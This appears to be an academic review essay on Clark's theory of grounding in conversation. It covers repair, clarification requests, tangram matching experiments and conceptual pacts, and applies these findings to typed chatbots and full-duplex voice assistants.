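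Email makes it even harder to know whether the other person has understood. If a message gets no reply, the sender can't tell whether the recipient never received it, received it but didn't read it, read it without understanding it, or understood it and chose not to answer.

Clark and Brennan sort media by eight constraints, each of which a medium either has or lacks. In 1991 they rated seven media, including face-to-face conversation and the telephone. The last two columns below are additions that apply the same definitions to a typed chatbot and to a voice assistant without a camera.

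| Constraint | What it means | Face to face | Telephone | Typed chatbot | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | The partners share a physical environment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cotemporality | One receives at about the time the other produces | Yes | Yes | Roughly, once the user presses send | Yes |
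| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes | No | Only in some systems |
| Sequentiality | Their turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewability | A partner can go back over earlier messages | No | No | Yes | Only with a transcript |
| Revisability | A partner can revise a message privately before sending it | No | No | Yes | No |

Of Clark and Brennan's seven media, the closest to typing with a chatbot is the terminal teleconference, in which two people typed to each other and could reread recent lines. A chatbot user can also revise a message before sending it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) write in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that text chat in general restricts the small acknowledgements listeners give while somebody is talking, but lets people inspect earlier turns and write more carefully.

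Of the five types of evidence, the chatbot doesn't provide continued attention, because it gives no sign of following while the user types. An acknowledgement would take up a whole turn, so the remaining options are to answer the request, paraphrase it, or repeat it. Repetition is especially weak evidence here because mishearing was hardly a risk with typed text.

The work is also divided unevenly, since a chatbot can produce a thousand words in seconds but the user has to read them. Suppose the chatbot has probability p of having misread a request, a wrong answer takes the user time R to read and correct, and a clarifying question takes the user time q to answer. If the question would clear up the misreading, asking it saves the user time on average when pR > q. With a one-in-ten chance of a misreading that would waste five minutes, the expected loss is thirty seconds, so a question that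 takes ten seconds to answer is worth asking. When the answer is a single line that the user can correct at once, the chatbot may as well guess.

Speech restores the intonation and timing that typing removes, but a voice assistant can acknowledge a user who is still speaking only if it can listen and talk at once, which engineers call full-duplex operation. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes traditional spoken systems as tied to rigid turn-taking, which rules out such acknowledgements. Newer products are full-duplex. In July 2026, Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* that the new mode would acknowledge users as they spoke. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published that September, the GPT-Live-1 model can listen and speak at the same time.

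A system that can listen while it talks may still rarely give this evidence. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex voice models, not including GPT-Live-1, on 4,691 cases, just over half of them drawn from recordings of real conversations. The four commercial models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and GPT-Realtime-2.1, gave a brief acknowledgement such as "mhm" in only 0.2 to 3.8 per cent of the cases that called for one. All four stopped talking every time a user interrupted, so they could hear the user while speaking, and the medium can't explain why they gave so few acknowledgements.

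Dong and colleagues also checked what the models did after an acknowledgement. A model that expresses uncertainty while the user is talking, for instance, should then ask a relevant question. Raon-SpeechChat, an open model trained specifically to give acknowledgements, produced them in 31 per cent of cases, by far the highest rate. Its later behaviour was consistent with them in only 43.5 per cent of those cases, so a user who took its "mhm" as evidence of understanding would often have been wrong.

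The models did no better at using evidence from the user. In some tests, the user made a brief remark that called for a shorter or simpler explanation. On average, the models correctly kept talking in more than 85 per cent of these tests, but when they did, they shortened or simplified the explanation only about one time in twenty. A human speaker who ignored such remarks would neglect half of the work that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark describe.

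### Can partners ground an utterance without sharing knowledge?

Cherubini and van der Pol (2005), in *Grounding is not Shared Understanding*, argue that two people can complete every step of the contribution model and still not know the same thing. In their main example, two people arrange by text message to meet at a church. One sends directions, and the other replies "Ok. I am on my way", sets off, and soon writes "I am lost". The directions didn't cover a junction on the route. On Cherubini and van der Pol's reading of the model, the "Ok" had already grounded the directions. They call this an "illusion of grounding".

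Cherubini and van der Pol see a similar problem in an online discussion between university students. One student asks what phenomenography, an approach to research on learning, is. The reply is about how an author called Laurillard evaluates it, which has the form of a relevant next turn but doesn't answer the question. They add that understanding comes in degrees, and that least effort is the wrong aim for learners, because what is enough to keep a conversation going may not be enough to learn from. They suggest looking at what people do next. If partners agree on a plan and then carry it out coherently, that is better evidence of shared knowledge than an "Ok".

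Clark's theory can account for much of this. The grounding criterion requires partners to believe they have understood each other, and that belief can be false. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say that partners may reopen something they have accepted if they find reason to think they were mistaken, as happens with "I am lost". The student's reply is also weak evidence of understanding by Clark and Schaefer's standard, which requires the next contribution to be relevant.

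A later exchange in the text messages supports the theory. The first person writes that they are waiting at "the red cross". The friend replies, "Found the red cross office. Where are you?", and learns that the first person meant a different cross. The reply showed how the friend had understood the words, so the mistake was discovered at once. The friend had answered the earlier directions with only "Ok", which hid the misunderstanding. If the friend had repeated the route as they pictured it, including the junction, the two might have noticed the problem before anyone set off.

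A defender could add that finding a church calls for a high standard of evidence, and that these two settled for too little. That may be true, but if one can explain every failure afterwards by saying that the partners set their standard too low, no failure could ever count against the theory. To avoid this, a researcher would need to say in advance how much evidence a given purpose requires.

The objection does succeed against anyone who measures understanding by counting acknowledgements. Poelitz and colleagues raise the same worry about language models. A model may settle on the same expressions as its user merely by repeating words already in the conversation. Their benchmark therefore has a person and a model solve a puzzle that requires them to coordinate their actions. A single action can still mislead, as when Barny sits down because his feet hurt, but a long series of correct actions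 is much harder to produce by accident.

### Three demands on a listener

In the theory, a listener has three separate things to do: understand what the speaker meant, give evidence of that understanding, and share with the speaker the belief that he has understood. A colleague who reads an email, grasps every point and never replies has understood it but given no evidence. A party guest who nods through a stranger's stories about six children may be giving evidence of an understanding that he doesn't have. The five-year-old may have understood the machine and said so, but his father remains unconvinced, so they do not yet share the belief. The two people looking for the church shared a belief that turned out to be false.

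For a machine, the evidence is the easiest of these to observe, because it is in the text or the recording. A machine's acknowledgements, however many it gives, don't settle whether it understands. The shared belief is harder to apply to machines. Poelitz and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to aim for mutual beliefs between people and language models, and anyone who thinks that a model has no beliefs will agree with them. But users do have beliefs about whether a chatbot has understood, and they will act on those beliefs. Researchers can test whether users are right without deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs.

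## What recorded conversations show

Clark and his colleagues drew on two collections of British talk. One consists of telephone calls in which customers asked a directory enquiries operator for somebody's number. The other is the London-Lund corpus, a large set of casual conversations that researchers secretly taped in and around universities. If people in a conversation look for positive evidence of understanding, they should be giving it throughout these recordings, in whatever form their purpose and medium allow.

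### Repeating, acknowledging and moving on

Clark and Brennan report that in the directory calls, where everybody wants the digits to be right, customers repeated the number back over 70 per cent of the time. For example, the operator says "It's Cambridge 12345", the customer says "12345", and the operator says "That's right". Operators often repeated back the names, towns and streets that customers gave them. They also split every number of seven or more digits into its usual groups, which are easier to repeat.

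This repetition can catch mistakes. In another conversation, a man gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, and the other person repeats it as "Forty-one". The man says "Nine, nine", and the other person replies "Forty-nine, Skipton Place". If the other person had only said "yes", neither would have noticed the mistake.

Casual talk demands less precision, but partners still respond to what they hear. After getting an answer, a questioner will often say something like "m" before going on. Clark and Schaefer cite a count by Stenström, who found such follow-ups after 41 per cent of answers in the London-Lund conversations. The figure was 36 per cent face to face and 50 per cent by telephone. The theory predicts more spoken follow-ups by telephone, where the other person can't see a nod. But people may also telephone for different reasons than they meet, and the count can't separate the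 two explanations.

The other 59 per cent of answers don't count against the theory, because a questioner who goes straight on to a relevant remark is also giving evidence of understanding. They hardly support it, though, since a questioner who took silence as a sign of understanding would go straight on too.

Longer turns are a better test. Oreström found that in turns of 30 words or more, listeners put in a "yes", a "quite" or an "m" after a median of only nine words. They spoke quietly and at a low pitch, and they overlapped with the speaker nearly half the time. If speakers needed to hear only about trouble, listeners would have little reason to respond this often. But they may also do it to show that they don't want to take over the talking.

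Speakers also leave room for a response. They may name a thing before saying something about it, like the tutor who mentioned the blue cap and waited for a "yep". Clark and Brennan cite a study of the London-Lund conversations in which listeners spoke after 29 per cent of the phrases that speakers placed at the front of a sentence in this way. Speakers paused after another 52 per cent, and listeners could have nodded then, but the transcripts don't record gestures or gaze.

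### How people organize repair

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), worked out how people deal with trouble in talk. The three were founders of conversation analysis, which studies everyday talk through detailed transcripts of recordings. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because people often repair things that aren't wrong. One man says "the bell r- the doorbell rang", though "bell" would have been fine. People also leave some errors unrepaired, as when a cosmetics saleswoman says "which is the newest fragrances" and neither she nor her customer corrects it. The number of repairs in a recording is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors.

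Schegloff and colleagues separate the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. A speaker who can't think of a name may start one that the listener finishes, and a listener who says "huh?" starts one that the speaker usually finishes. The chances to start come in a fixed order:

1. The speaker can start a repair during the turn that contains the trouble.
2. The speaker can start one in the brief gap after that turn.
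3. The listener can start one in the next turn.
4. If the listener's reply shows a misunderstanding, the speaker can start one in the turn after that.

Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them, because they get two chances to do so before the listener gets one, and they usually succeed within the same turn. Listeners ask for clarification to resolve the problems that remain.

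According to Schegloff's *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition* (1991), conversation regularly provides only four chances to catch a misunderstanding. In one of his examples, Annie and Zebrach are looking at a map, and Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open. Zebrach says "Most of 'em" and points to several places, and Annie says that she doesn't mean the shelters, she means the roads. Zebrach had heard "ones" correctly but thought it referred to shelters, which is State 2. The confident answer suggests that Zebrach believed it was State 3.

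These findings all come from conversations in English. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, Moerman examined recordings in three Tai dialects, including Siamese, and found that repair was organized in the same way. One comparison with a distant language makes the pattern less likely to be a local habit, though it can't show that the pattern is universal.

### What a listener's question reveals

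Listeners can start a repair in several ways, some of which identify the problem more precisely than others. "Huh?" and "what?" give almost no indication of where the problem is. In one of Schegloff and colleagues' recordings, Sue complains that "all these semis were going by at night", and Bob asks "All the what?" He has heard the words around "semis", so he is in State 1 for that word alone. A listener can also repeat a phrase with a questioning tone, or offer an interpretation, as in "Joe Wright you mean?"

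Clark and Schaefer's definitions seem to make the listener's state easy to work out. "Pardon?" suggests that the listener is in State 1 for everything the speaker just said. "Which boy?" suggests State 2, because the listener has heard the phrase but can't tell who it refers to.

But the same question can reflect different states of understanding. In one recording, a woman is told that Sibbie's sister has had a baby boy and asks "Who?" The other speaker repeats "Sibbie's sister", and the woman replies "Oh really?" She had apparently missed the name. In another recording, Sarah tells Leon "sorry she's taken", and he also asks "Who?" Sarah answers "Cath Long". Leon had heard "she" but didn't know who it referred to.

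In *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (2001), Purver, Ginzburg and Healey counted how often speakers used each form of question for each kind of trouble in understanding. They took stretches of 200 turns from 59 transcripts in the British National Corpus, about 150,000 words, and marked every clarification request. Requests made up just under 3 per cent of the sentences, and over 96 per cent of the requests concerned something said no more than four sentences earlier.

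For each request, they recorded what the listener was asking about: the words themselves ("What did you say?"), the meaning of an expression ("What do you mean by that?"), or whether the speaker was really saying or asking a particular thing ("Are you telling me there were only two?"). The table gives the four most common forms. The last three columns show how requests of each form divide, calculated from the published counts and leaving out a few corrections and oddities.

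| Form of the request | Share of all requests | About the words | About a meaning | Checking what the speaker is saying or asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pardon?", "What?", "Eh?" | 31% | 81% | 17% | 0% |
| A repeated phrase, such as "Two people?" | 29% | 1% | 6% | 87% |
| A question in new words, such as "What do you mean?" | 14% | 5% | 56% | 32% |
| A bare question word, such as "Who?" | 13% | 16% | 0% | 84% |

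"Pardon?" and similar questions usually point to State 1, but about one in six concerned meaning. Repeated phrases are less informative about the listener's state. Somebody who asks "Two people?" has probably heard the words and may have understood them too. If his interpretation is right, he was already in State 3 and only wanted to be sure. Barbara's "have a car?" has the same form, which is another reason to hesitate before putting her in State 2.

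These counts depend on one annotator's judgment. When a request was ambiguous, the annotator looked at how the speaker answered it and whether the listener seemed satisfied, as with the second question about spunyarn. If the listener didn't react, the annotator assumed that the answer had dealt with the right problem. This rule is practical, but it treats silence as a sign of understanding, the assumption Clark and Schaefer warned against.

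Schlangen and Fernández's *Speaking through a noisy channel* (2007) gives firmer evidence linking the form of a request to trouble hearing. In their experiment, pairs of people cooperated on a task by voice alone, with about a tenth of one speaker's signal replaced by noise at random points. Listeners then made more requests of the form that researchers had already associated with hearing trouble. The experimenters didn't have to infer from the requests that listeners had missed something, because they had removed parts of the signal themselves.

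Tone of voice helps as well. In *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues*, Rodríguez and Schlangen (2004) found that the intonation of a request was related to how people interpreted it. A program that works from text alone doesn't have this clue. Purver and colleagues imagine a travel system that asks a caller to choose between Paris and Amsterdam. If the caller says "Paris?" as a question and the system takes it as a choice, it will book a ticket the caller didn't ask for.

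### Benotti and Blackburn's method

The form of a request does not reliably indicate how to classify it, so Benotti and Blackburn annotate recordings using their own test. They put "Ok, I did it" or a similar phrase in front of a turn. If the phrase shows success at one of Clark's four levels and the turn makes no sense after it, the turn is a request for clarification at that level.

They applied the method to recordings of pairs playing a three-dimensional video game. One player had a map and a list of tasks, and directed a partner who moved through the game. Both could see the partner's view. At one point the director says "we have to put it in cabinet nine", and the partner replies "yeah they're not numbered".

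The reply "they're not numbered" shows a problem at Level 3, understanding. The partner could naturally have said "I heard you, but they're not numbered", so hearing wasn't the problem. "I can see which one is cabinet nine, but they're not numbered" would be odd, because the missing numbers are why the partner can't tell which cabinet it is. An annotator who searched only for questions would have missed the problem, because the reply is a statement.

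The director then says that the cabinet is back where the partner started. The partner asks, "do I have to go back up the steps?" This question would be odd after "I've gone back there" but natural after "I know where you mean". Benotti and Blackburn place the question at Level 4, where the listener deals with what the speaker has proposed.

Two people, one of them an author, annotated the recordings. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. Benotti and Blackburn compared the results with three earlier collections: British conversations that Purver had annotated, Rodríguez and Schlangen's recordings of people building a model plane, and telephone calls to a travel agent that Rieser and Moore studied in 2005. For the video game, their text and their summary table give different figures, so the last row below shows both.

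| Conversations | Requests as a share of turns | Hearing (Level 2) | Understanding (Level 3) | Proposal (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General British talk | 3.1% | 31% | 47% | 2% |
| Travel bookings by telephone | 4.6% | 32% | 40% | 12% |
| Building a model plane | 5.8% | 12% | 50% | 22% |
| Moving through a video game | 6.5% or 6.8% | 2% or 9% | 31% or 32% | 65% or 53% |

The game players had reliable headsets, which explains why so few of their requests were about hearing. Benotti and Blackburn suggest several reasons for the many requests at Level 4. Only the director knew the tasks, the partner could see at once when an instruction didn't work, and both lost money if the partner pressed a wrong button. This fits the idea that people demand more evidence of understanding when more depends on it. But the four settings differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which difference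 matters.

Requests at Level 4 also come from listeners in different states. Schlöder and Fernández (2015), in *Clarifying Intentions in Dialogue*, distinguish two. In one example from recorded design meetings, a speaker says "I think that's all" and a colleague asks "Meeting's over?" The colleague has understood the words but isn't sure what the speaker intended, which is State 2. In another, a speaker says "I'd say two" and a colleague asks "Why?" This colleague knows what the speaker meant but wants a reason before agreeing, which is State 3.

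Schlöder and Fernández classed 53 of the 338 questions found in a search of the meetings as attempts to recognize the speaker's intention. In another 77, the listener had recognized the intention but not yet accepted it. A further 78 concerned hearing or the literal content. More than a third of the requests they could classify therefore came from listeners who had already understood, so counting every clarification request as a failure of understanding would overstate the number of failures.

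### What the transcript leaves out

An analyst can only infer a listener's state from what the listener says and does. Clark and Schaefer admit that they can't always be sure what their speakers believed, and that some of their analyses have plausible alternatives. Schlöder and Fernández describe annotators as overhearers with indirect access to people's intentions. Their own annotators had at least ten utterances of context before each exchange and still found 40 of the 338 questions too ambiguous to classify. Annotators who agree may be making the same mistake, since they are reading the same words.

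Even "oh" is uncertain evidence. Schegloff points out that people who say it claim to have just learned or realized something, whether or not they have. In one of his recordings, a woman asks her roommate what Stuart, the roommate's boyfriend, had to say. "Didn't I tell you?" asks the roommate. The woman says no. The roommate tells her "He's coming", and she replies "Oh that's right", adding that he is going to Berkeley. Schegloff observes that she could have hidden that she had forgotten by reacting as if the news were new to her. Her mention of Berkeley is much better evidence than her "oh", because her roommate hadn't just told her that.

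An acknowledgement can even reveal a misunderstanding. A man telephones a radio programme about an earlier caller, a woman who had signed a contract for her under-age son, and tells the host about a judge who declared a similar contract void. The host says "mm hm" at each pause, and says it again when the man has finished, as though there were more to come. A count of acknowledgements would not distinguish this last "mm hm" from the others, but the man realizes from it that the host has missed the point, and he explains that the case could help the woman.

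These inferences also rely on knowledge of people. In the noise experiment, people who couldn't hear asked the sort of question typical of listeners with that problem. A chatbot can also write "Do you mean the first one?", but recordings of people give no reason to assume that the same kind of trouble prompted the question.

The largest gap is misunderstandings that nobody notices. Schegloff limits repair to differences in understanding that show up in the talk itself, and an analyst finds a misunderstanding mainly because one of the speakers found it first. Zebrach's mistake came out because Zebrach pointed at the map. If the answer had stopped at "Most of 'em", Annie could have left believing that most of the roads were closed, and the transcript would show a question followed by a relevant answer. To detect that misunderstanding, a researcher would have to know what Annie meant from a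 source other than the conversation.

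## Experiments with people: does taking part improve understanding?

Psychologists running an experiment can know what a speaker meant without relying on the conversation, because they give the speaker a specific thing to describe. If the speaker, called the director, must get a partner to pick out a particular picture, the partner's choice shows whether the description worked, regardless of what either of them believes.

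### The matching task

Robert Krauss and his colleagues devised the matching task in the 1960s, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs adapted it for the experiment they published in 1986. Two Stanford students sat with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, black shapes that may look like people or animals but have no standard names. One student, the director, had cards that were already in order, and the other, the matcher, had to arrange hers the same way. They could say as much as they liked. The experimenters then shuffled both sets and started another round.

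Eight pairs each played six rounds in about 25 minutes and misplaced only 2 per cent of the figures. In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns for each figure. By the sixth, they needed 8 words and about one turn.

One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that gave the matcher a chance to object. In the third round it was "the person ice skating, with two arms", and from the fourth round on it was "the ice skater".

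Matchers helped choose these descriptions. When one director described a figure as somebody carrying a thing like an upside-down hat, the matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director agreed, and in the next round called the figure "the guy pointing to the left". Matchers asked for more detail about 36 per cent of the figures in the first round but only 3 per cent in the last.

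The descriptions get shorter partly because the listener replies. Krauss and Weinheimer had already found that people shorten their descriptions less when they talk into a tape recorder, so practice from describing the same thing six times can't fully explain the change.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also considered whether directors were saying just enough to rule out the remaining cards. Descriptions got shorter within each round, as fewer cards were left to confuse. In the first round they shrank by 4.6 words from each position to the next, but in the sixth by only 0.4. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the decline should have been equally steep in every round if directors were only ruling out cards. The difference between rounds is weaker evidence than it seems, because directors in the sixth round averaged eight words per figure and had few left to cut.

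### People who hear everything but can't reply

If understanding depends on working with the speaker, a listener who can't reply should understand less, even if she hears every word. Michael Schober and Clark tested this in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). A director told a matcher how to arrange 12 figures, while a third person listened and tried to arrange them too. All three began as strangers with the same background information, but only the matcher could speak to the director.

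The matchers were more accurate than the overhearers. Overhearers who started listening in the third round did worse than those who heard the whole conversation, but still much better than chance.

Schober and Clark's explanation is that a matcher can keep asking until she has found the figure, and the director moves on once she seems satisfied. An overhearer must rely on a description that satisfied somebody else. She may hear every word of "the guy pointing to the left" correctly (State 2) and still not know which figure it means. The matcher heard the same words, so hearing can't explain her advantage. Part of it could be that she paid closer attention because the director was depending on her.

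A later experiment makes haste and lack of interest less likely explanations. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) showed outsiders transcripts of matching games played by text chat, one at a time, and paid them a bonus for each figure they identified. In the first comparison of early and late rounds, these readers chose the right figure 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent expected from guessing. The original matchers had done better, but the readers saw the transcripts in random order, so they also lacked the players' shared history.

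Outsiders found a description harder to understand when it was unlike those other groups had used. Descriptions from the last round were only slightly harder than those from the first, and in some conditions no harder. So most outsiders can understand the short names that partners settle on, such as "the ice skater", even if they would have called the figure a ballerina.

These results matter for any system trained on other people's talk. A language model in training is in the position of an overhearer. It receives the words but can't ask the speakers what they meant, and they don't adapt their explanations to it. Learning from millions of conversations therefore doesn't guarantee that it understands them as the participants did. But overhearers can work out a good deal, and a chatbot talking to a user is no longer an overhearer, because the user is addressing it and it can ask what the user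 means.

### Listening in as a recognized participant

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, asked whether speakers assume they share common ground with someone who has listened in. A director played six rounds with one matcher and then six with a second, who had spent the first six rounds in one of four places. Eight groups of three people took part for each place.

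| Second matcher's place during the first six rounds | Last round with first matcher | First round with second matcher | Director's words per figure in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent beside the director, seeing the figures | 44 seconds | 70 seconds | 15 |
| In another room, seeing the figures and hearing everything by video | 55 seconds | 128 seconds | 23 |
| In the same room, hearing everything but not seeing the figures | 50 seconds | 217 seconds | 46 |
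| In another room, hearing nothing | 48 seconds | 196 seconds | 30 |

People who had heard the whole conversation without seeing the figures were no faster than complete newcomers. They knew the director called something "the stair climber", but they had never seen the figure it referred to.

The people watching by video had the same information as the silent person beside the director, and the director knew it, yet their first round took almost twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers explain more to outsiders because they are less sure what outsiders have taken in. People may also concentrate less on a screen in another room. Those watching by video also came from a different university, though their directors had been as fast as the others with the first matcher. Errors were equally rare in all four conditions.

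### Watching the listener work

In the matching task, the director can't see what the matcher is doing. Clark and Krych compared this with letting the director watch. In their experiment, a director told a builder how to copy ten models, each made of six to eight large Lego blocks. For 14 pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director, and another 14 pairs worked without the barrier.

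When directors could see the blocks, pairs took an average of 90 seconds and 213 words per model, compared with 194 seconds and 450 words when they couldn't. Accuracy was almost the same, with mistakes in five of 140 models when the blocks were visible and seven of 140 when they were hidden. Whether partners could see each other's faces made no measurable difference.

The videotapes show why the speeds differed. Builders would hold a block just above where they thought it belonged and wait for the director to say whether it was right. In one pair, Jane was halfway through telling Ken where to put a block when he held it over the right spot. She broke off within 0.3 seconds to say "yes", then finished her sentence. When the director couldn't see the blocks, builders had to describe what they had done, and pairs spent 21 per cent of their time checking, compared with 5 per cent when the director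 could see them.

Directors trusted what builders did more than what they said. One director, Helen, asked her builder, Molly, to take a green piece. Molly said "m-hm" but didn't move, so Helen described the piece again. Molly nodded and said "m-hm" again, but reached for the piece only after the next instruction.

Clark and Krych also had ten directors record their instructions for builders who would hear them later. These builders could pause and rewind the tape, yet they made mistakes in 39 per cent of the models, compared with 5 per cent for pairs who could talk but had the blocks hidden. The directors seem to have been largely to blame. One builder got all ten models wrong, and another builder given the same recording got nine wrong. Taking part evidently improves the speaker's instructions as well as the listener's understanding.

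In *Listeners as Co-narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) criticized what Schober and Clark had called the autonomous view of conversation, in which speakers deliver polished monologues. In their experiments, people told a stranger about a close call of their own. When the experimenters distracted the listener, narrators told their stories less well, especially the dramatic ending.

### Conceptual pacts

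Older theories, in which a speaker says just enough to single out one thing, leave out the history between two partners. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, describe the version that psychologist David Olson published in 1970. On Olson's account, a speaker referring to a small circle next to a large one has to say "the small circle", but could say "the circle" if the large one weren't there.

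Brennan and Clark tested this kind of theory in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), using pictures of everyday objects. When a set included several shoes, directors had to be specific and might say "the loafer". Later the experimenters took away the other shoes, so "the shoe" was enough. Directors often kept saying "loafer", and were more likely to if they had used the word many times before. With a new partner, they were more willing to go back to "shoe".

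Brennan and Clark concluded that a speaker who calls something a "loafer" is proposing a way of thinking about it. If the partner accepts, the two have a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement that they can later simplify or drop. Different pairs make different pacts, and people in two separate conversations had only about a 10 per cent chance of choosing the same term for the same object.

Listeners also seem to keep track of who made the agreement. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan had a speaker and a listener settle on a name for an object. Then either the same speaker or a new one used a different name for it. Listeners took longer to find the object when the original speaker used the different name than when a new speaker did, which suggests that they expected only the original speaker to keep to the agreement.

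### Do people start from their own point of view?

Boaz Keysar and his colleagues doubt that people consult common ground as readily as Clark supposes. As Horton and Gerrig (2005) summarize this view, people start from the information that is easiest to reach, including things only they know, and adjust for their partner afterwards.

In an experiment that Keysar, Barr, Balin and Brauner published in 2000, a participant and a director sat on opposite sides of an upright grid of compartments. Some compartments were closed on the director's side, and the participant could see which ones. Suppose the participant sees three candles, and the smallest is in a compartment closed to the director. When the director asks for "the small candle", she must mean the smaller of the two she can see. Participants often looked first at the smallest candle, and sometimes reached for it.

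Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) made the private knowledge even more obvious by having participants hide an object, such as a roll of sticky tape, in a bag themselves. A director who didn't know what was in the bag then asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette. Most participants reached for the bag at least once. They had heard the words correctly and had all the information they needed to understand the director, but for that moment they were in State 2.

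Speakers can be self-centred as well. Horton and Keysar (1996) had people describe a shape, such as a circle, that was next to a larger one the listener either could or couldn't see. Speakers with time to plan were more likely to say "small" when the listener could see both circles. This difference disappeared under time pressure.

Clark's group had some evidence that listeners use common ground. In an experiment that Clark and Bangerter recount, a student showed people on campus a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing beside his less famous budget director, David Stockman. When the student asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80 per cent answered "Reagan" and nobody answered "Stockman". When he asked whether they had "any idea at all who this man is", 20 per cent said "Stockman" and nobody said "Reagan". The rest asked which man he meant. People clearly took account of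 what the student seemed to think they knew. But their answers don't show what they considered first, so the experiment can't settle the dispute with Keysar.

Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) replied more directly, pointing out that the hidden candle in Keysar's grid fitted the word "small" better than the one the director meant. When they made the hidden and shared objects identical, listeners preferred the shared one from very early on, though they still sometimes looked at the hidden one.

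Later work has supported parts of both positions. Barr (2008) found that listeners look towards shared objects before the speaker names anything, but a hidden object with a similar-sounding name still distracts them once they hear the word. Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016) proposed that listeners give some weight to both points of view at once, and showed that such a model could account for results that had seemed to conflict.

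Speakers may need less information about their partners than the dispute suggests. In Galati and Brennan's *Attenuating information in spoken communication* (2010), people told the same cartoon story twice to one listener and once to another. They used fewer words and less detail for a listener who had already heard it, regardless of the order of the tellings. Galati and Brennan argue that a speaker can do this by remembering only whether the listener has heard the story before. Horton and Gerrig similarly argue that ordinary memory explains much of how speakers adapt to their partners, because seeing a partner can remind a speaker of what they have discussed.

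Keysar's findings count against any version of the theory in which listeners consider only common ground from the start, but they are weaker evidence against the rest of it. If people regularly begin from their own point of view, partners have more reason to look for evidence that they have understood each other. In an ordinary conversation, a director who saw the listener reach for the wrong candle would say "no, the other one".

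### Do partners simply copy each other?

In *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* (2004), Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that partners come to understand each other largely through priming. Hearing a word or a grammatical construction makes a person more likely to use it soon afterwards, so the partners' words and sentences become more alike. Pickering and Garrod argue that this similarity spreads to how the partners picture the situation, and that each partner therefore needs to work out what the other knows mainly when something has gone wrong.

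There is good evidence that people copy each other in this way. Garrod and Anderson (1987) recorded pairs playing a maze game in which they had to tell each other where they were. Each pair settled on one way of describing positions, such as counting rows and columns, usually without discussing it. Branigan, Pickering and Cleland (2000) had people take turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly following a script. If the partner had just used a construction like "the pirate giving the cake to the sailor", people tended to use the same construction for an unrelated picture.

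Priming could help to explain why people keep using "the ice skater" from round to round, but it doesn't explain as well what happens when their partner changes. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment, the directors were using short names by the end of their six rounds with the first matcher. If recent use were all that mattered, they should have kept using those names with everyone. Instead, they went from 8 words per figure to 30 with a newcomer, but only from 9 to 15 with somebody who had been sitting beside them.

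People's beliefs about a partner also affect how much they copy. Branigan and colleagues (2011) found that people reused a partner's words more when they thought the partner was a computer, and most when they thought it was a basic one. A purely automatic process shouldn't depend on such beliefs.

In everyday talk, copying may be less common than the laboratory results suggest. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) compared real conversations with artificial ones made by mixing turns from different conversations. People repeated their partner's sentence structures less often than chance would predict. In *Understanding Dialogue* (2021), Pickering and Garrod gave more attention than before to how partners monitor and control what they are doing together.

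Priming probably explains some of the repeated wording that Clark attributes to agreement, since people can reuse a word they have just heard without deciding to. A matcher who says "ice skater" may have accepted the director's way of seeing the figure, or may just be repeating the last name she heard.

### Choosing the right card

The experiments strongly support Clark's claim that speakers and listeners work together. Taking part improves understanding across different materials and measures, and the videotapes show speakers changing their sentences because of what a listener has just done. But the researchers measured times, words and errors, which don't establish whether partners also aim for a mutual belief that they have understood each other, as the theory says. A pair could get through all six rounds by correcting mistakes as they arose, without either partner having a belief about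 the other's beliefs.

The grounding criterion is also largely untested. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs assume that their students set a high standard because they had to place every figure correctly, but didn't compare them with students who had less reason to be careful. They acknowledge that their findings "don't bear directly" on how much understanding is enough for a given purpose.

A correct card doesn't always show that the matcher was in State 3, either. If she has placed eleven of the twelve figures correctly, she can place the last one without a description. Even with many cards left, a rough match between words and shapes may be enough. Boyce and colleagues found that a program that scores how well a text fits a picture did far better than chance on the same transcripts, though not as well as people.

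Two people can also choose the same card while seeing different things in it. One pair in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment never agreed on what a figure looked like, and the director called it "your monk and my machine-gun". A matcher who placed the card correctly had understood the director if he meant only that this card came next, but not if he wanted her to see the figure as he did. The order of the cards would be the same in both cases.

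The task also limits what a speaker can mean. The matcher knows before anyone speaks that the director wants her to put a card in a certain place. But when Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", she may be passing on news or hinting that he should say goodbye. Bob could point to Connie's photograph without knowing which Ann meant.

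## Dialogue systems built on the states

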